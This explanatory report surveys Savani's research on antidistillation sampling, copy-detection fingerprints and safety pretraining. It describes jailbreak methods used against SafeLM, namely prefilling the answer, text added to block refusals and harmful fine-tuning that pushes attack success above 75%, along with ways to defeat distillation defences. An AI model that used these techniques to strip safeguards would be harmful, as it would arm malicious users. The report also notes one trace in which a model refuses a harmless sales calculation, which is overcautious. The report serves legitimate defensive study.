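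A longer run, trained on GenEval's own scores for 400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), gave a larger difference. The new method reached 0.87, and the paper lists Flow-GRPO at 0.72 for the same computing time. However, Liu and colleagues report a final score of 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, so the 0.72 is probably an intermediate result from their training. The comparison suggests the new method learns faster, but not that it ends up better.

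When Savani and colleagues trained models to write legible text in images, training with Flow-GRPO broke down after about 500 steps, while their own method kept improving. But Liu and colleagues had used Flow-GRPO to raise accuracy on a similar task from 59% to 92%, so the breakdown probably had more to do with the settings of this experiment than with Flow-GRPO in general.

Other groups were working on the same problem. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness only at chosen steps, so that differences between the finished images come from those steps. It also gives more weight to early, noisier steps. Another method, Granular-GRPO, trains only the first 8 of 16 steps. Savani and colleagues argue that their method doesn't require choosing steps or weights by hand, because the gains show which steps matter. But TempFlow-GRPO has the advantage of scoring finished images,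 while the gains depend on estimates that may be wrong.

Savani and colleagues ran TempFlow-GRPO's published code and found that their own method was about 1.5 times faster per epoch (one round of training). They did not compare image quality, so it is unclear which way of assigning credit works best.

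## What AI safety research has Savani done, and what views has Savani stated?

Savani has co-written three papers on making language models safer or harder to copy. Two of them deal with distillation and one with pretraining.

### Antidistillation sampling

A reasoning trace is valuable to a competitor because it shows how to solve a problem, not just the answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project in which training on tens of thousands of traces was enough for a student model to outperform o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

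In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues let the teacher go on showing its traces but changed how it picks each token:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T) + \lambda\, \hat\Delta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $x_{t+1}$ is the next token and $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's weights. The first term is the teacher's usual score for each possible token, divided by the temperature $\tau$. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The second term, $\hat\Delta$, estimates how much training on each token would harm a student's performance. The owner chooses $\lambda$. At zero the teacher behaves normally, and higher values give more protection but make the teacher less accurate. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

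The owner can't know which student a competitor will use, so the method estimates the harm on a stand-in, the proxy student. In principle, the owner could train the proxy on a candidate token for one step and measure how much its loss rises on a set of test problems. But a vocabulary can contain over 100,000 tokens, and the teacher would need this measurement for all of them each time it generated a token.

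For a small training step, the harm is roughly proportional to the inner product of two gradients:

$$\left\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P) \right\rangle$$

where $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights and $\ell$ for its loss on the test problems. The result is large when a change that makes the token more likely also raises the loss. An inner product is the same in either order, so the authors could turn the calculation round. They shifted the proxy's weights in the direction that raises the loss and looked at which tokens became more likely:

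$$\hat\Delta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P - \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P))}{2\epsilon}$$

This is a finite difference, an estimate of a slope from two nearby points. The owner computes $\nabla \ell$ once and saves two copies of the proxy, one slightly worse at the test problems and one slightly better. Running both copies gives $\hat\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary at once.

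Suppose the teacher samples one of two tokens at a temperature of 1, with a 60% probability of A and a 40% probability of B. The worse copy of the proxy gives B a probability of 22%, and the better copy gives it 18%. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\hat\Delta$ is about 10 for B and −2.5 for A. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the teacher now samples B about 56% of the time.

The proxy in the experiments was about half the size of the teacher, so running it twice per token roughly doubled the computation. A smaller proxy would add less. Computing the inner product directly gave similar results but made sampling about eight times slower.

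The teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had produced by distillation. The proxy, Qwen2.5, and the student, Llama 3.2, each had 3 billion weights and came from different model families. The tests used GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. For comparison, the researchers also made the teacher's traces worse in a simpler way, by raising the temperature.

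On MMLU, the teacher normally scored 72% and the student scored up to 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost 4 points left the student at 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by the same 4 points, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. In another test, the teacher dropped from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%. On GSM8K, the method could make the student do worse than an untrained copy that had a few worked examples in its prompt, while the teacher still scored 70%. Raising the temperature alone had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

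During this training, the student's loss fell as usual on the traces it was trained on but rose on traces held back for testing. What it learned from the traces made it worse at the task.

The teacher's scores count only final answers. After each trace, the researchers added a "Final Answer" heading and had the teacher write 32 more tokens, so it could score well even if the trace was hard to read. One example, from a setting with 82% accuracy, is sound apart from a few stray words such as "beverage". Another, from a setting with about 71% accuracy, starts by repeating the word "fiber" and refusing to help with sales calculations, then gives a correct solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the method as pioneering but reports similar flaws, including traces that switch to another language after a question in English. The accuracy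 figures therefore understate the loss to users who want to read the reasoning.

### How well the protection holds

The original tests assumed a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on every trace received. *The Distillation Game* (2026) criticises the use of this assumption across the field, because a realistic copier may filter the traces or give more weight to the useful ones.

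In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the success of antidistillation sampling depends on what the copier can do, using the same models and 5,231 GSM8K questions. They tested only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. The traces often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training made the student significantly more accurate than in the original evaluation. This requires no extra questions or knowledge of the defence. The researchers also varied how many times the copier could ask and whether it could write the start of the teacher's response. They concluded that small changes like these can reverse the verdict on whether the defence works.

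Someone copying a model can also continue training after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a group based mainly at Oxford distilled a student with half a billion weights from a teacher with 1.5 billion. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three made the student worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on normal traces. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so the altered traces had still helped. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to be worth copying or using.

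This is the most serious result against the method, because companies that copy models probably use reinforcement learning afterwards. The tests used very small models and only mathematics problems, so larger models might behave differently. The Oxford group also found that settings strong enough to hurt the student usually hurt the teacher a lot. In the original paper, the student had lost nine points when the teacher lost one.

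There is less evidence on larger students. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* points out that earlier defences, including antidistillation sampling, had worked only on students with fewer than 4 billion weights. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) later included a student with 8 billion weights in a comparison of three defences. Its own method, which changes the teacher's writing style, protected about as well as antidistillation sampling and needed much less preparation and less computation per answer.

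### Fingerprints for copied models

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and colleagues tried to detect copying instead of preventing it. Savani is the third of eight authors. The method builds on a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens (two in these experiments) determine a "green list" containing half of the vocabulary. The teacher model adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. Its text therefore contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and a student model trained on that text develops a weaker form of the same bias.

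To check a suspected copy, the owner gives it $n$ pieces of text and measures $g$, the average probability that its next token is green. A model that never trained on the teacher's text should average about 0.5. The chance that such a model would score $g$ or higher is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g - 0.5)^2\right)$$

With 10,000 pieces of text, an average of 0.51 gives a $p$-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence, while an average of 0.52 gives about 0.0003.

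The ordinary watermark gives every green token the same bonus, even one that makes no sense in the sentence. Xu and colleagues used a proxy student to estimate which tokens would do most to teach a student the preference. Their adjustment for token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = q_t \left(\mathbb{I}[t \in S] - L\right)$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the proxy gives to the token, $S$ is the green list and $L$ is the total probability of all green tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{I}[t \in S]$ equals 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. If $L$ is 0.6, a green token with a probability of 0.5 gets an adjustment of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0004. A non-green token with a probability of 0.3 gets −0.18. The teacher therefore favours green tokens that already fit the sentence.

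This formula comes from the same inner product as antidistillation sampling, with the probability of green tokens in place of the loss. To avoid a compute-intensive calculation at every token, the authors assumed that training affects each token's score about equally and independently. They proved that this holds exactly when the proxy's last layer is the only trainable one. For a whole network it is an approximation, and the evidence for it is that the method works.

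On GSM8K, the new method lowered the $p$-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. On OASST1, a collection of conversations with no single right answer, quality was measured by how likely the original teacher would have been to write the same text. The new method gave stronger detection for the same loss of quality there and on programming problems. The advantage held whether or not the student was the same model as the proxy.

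A $p$-value of 0.01 still means that up to one in a hundred models that didn't copy the teacher would be flagged, so an owner would want stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Stronger fingerprints make the teacher less accurate. To test students trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, the researchers used a setting at which the teacher got only 52% of GSM8K problems right. Detection weakened as the share of marked text fell. The researchers suggest that owners mark only the answers to requests that look like attempts at copying.

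### Safety or commercial protection

Savani, Trockman and colleagues give three reasons for antidistillation sampling. Published traces reveal the owner's intellectual property. The threat of copying encourages companies to hide or shorten their traces, which leaves ordinary users with less. And a distilled model often loses the teacher's safeguards, so it can produce harmful content that the teacher would refuse to write.

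The last reason is the clearest one for calling this safety research. The Oxford group makes the same point and adds that models without safeguards become more dangerous as they get better at acting on their own. In April 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that describes unauthorised copying by certain foreign organisations as a threat to national security, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

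But the experiments measure whether the student gets worse at mathematics and general knowledge, not whether it becomes less likely to help someone do harm. The method works with any loss that has a gradient, so an owner could in principle choose test problems that represent a dangerous skill, but the experiments did not include this.

The argument about access is also plausible, because several companies now show only summaries of their models' reasoning. The summaries may offer little protection. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a weak model expanded summaries into full-length traces, and after reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded traces did about as well as students trained on the original ones. If antidistillation sampling protected better than a summary, companies could show more reasoning without losing protection. It is not yet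 a good replacement, given the flaws in its traces and the results on further training.

The commercial motive is clearer. The conclusion of *Antidistillation Sampling* is mostly about companies protecting valuable assets. The impact statement in the fingerprinting paper is about intellectual property and enforcing licences, though Xu and colleagues add that reliable detection may encourage companies to keep releasing their best models. Nathan Lambert, writing about the wider debate rather than Savani's work, warns in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that careless talk about "distillation attacks" could make a common research technique look like a crime.

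On current evidence, both papers help owners' commercial interests more than they help safety. The safety benefit depends on the protection lasting through further training, and the Oxford results suggest it often doesn't.

### Safety pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked on safety more directly. Maini, Goyal and Sam share first place on the paper. The authors argue that safety training in post-training only hides what a model has already learned from harmful text, so they changed the pretraining data in four steps:

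1. Filtering. A model from OpenAI scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The authors used these scores to train a classifier that could sort the full collection.
2. Rephrasing. Another model rewrote moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the dangers. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This produced about 100 billion tokens of new text.
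3. Training on refusals. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. The authors then turned these conversations into articles on the moral reasons for refusing.
4. Tagging. The authors inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, so that the model would associate the marker with such text.

The marker also makes possible a new decoding method called SafeBeam. The model keeps several possible continuations of its answer and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It drops the half in which the marker is most likely, then goes on with the most probable remaining continuation.

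The resulting models, called SafeLM, have 1.7 billion weights. The authors compared them with a model that had ordinary pretraining, and gave all the models the same kind of safety training afterwards. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with:

| When tested | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
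| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The main result in the conference version's abstract, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from the bottom row, which covers models given harmless extra training on school mathematics. That training undid most of the ordinary model's safety training, which supports the paper's claim that post-training alone is fragile. Just over half of the improvement came from the new pretraining data and the rest from SafeBeam. SafeBeam is optional for whoever runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can switch it off.

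Filtering alone raised the attack success rate. After the mathematics training, the rate was 43.8% for a model trained only on the safest pages, compared with 38.8% for one trained on everything. The researchers think the filtered model had never learned to recognise harmful material. Adding the rephrased pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1% and adding the moral articles lowered it to 23.0%. SafeLM did about as well as the ordinary model on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

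Roger Dearnaley welcomed the paper enthusiastically on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later outside test, found that SafeLM and an ordinary model with safety training both refused nearly all direct requests. However, both often complied when an attacker wrote the first words of the answer or added text designed to prevent a refusal. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, SafeLM's attack success rate rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues had tested only harmless fine-tuning, so the results don't conflict, but they show that the protection has narrow limits.

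Li and colleagues explain this with a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text explaining how to cause a harmful effect but kept warnings about side effects. A model trained on the rest could still work backwards from the warnings, and it gave harmful advice in 31% of attacks that supplied the start of its answer. Rewriting the harmful texts instead of removing them did not help; the rate was 43%. Their method, which inserts a safety judgement after every passage of training text, reduced the rate to 8%. But it has a weakness similar to SafeLM's. When an attacker had full control of a larger model trained this way, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 79.5%.

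Other researchers have extended the approach from harmful text to text about AI itself. According to Li and colleagues, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, found that adding positive writing about well-behaved AI systems substantially reduced misaligned actions in the resulting model.

### Stated views

Savani has said very little publicly about AI safety outside joint work, and no solo talk, interview or article on the subject appears to be public. In a summary of the doctoral work, Savani lists safety among its aims but does not explain what safety means there or which risks matter most.

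The closest Savani has come to stating views on AI safety is a 2026 blog post written with Trockman, "Antidistillation preserves AI openness, originality, and safety". Its title shows that they defend the method on more than commercial grounds. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* cites the post on the danger that copying gives malicious users powerful models without safeguards. Because the post is joint, it doesn't show which arguments Savani considers most important. Savani has not publicly taken an individual position on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, or on how governments should regulate it.
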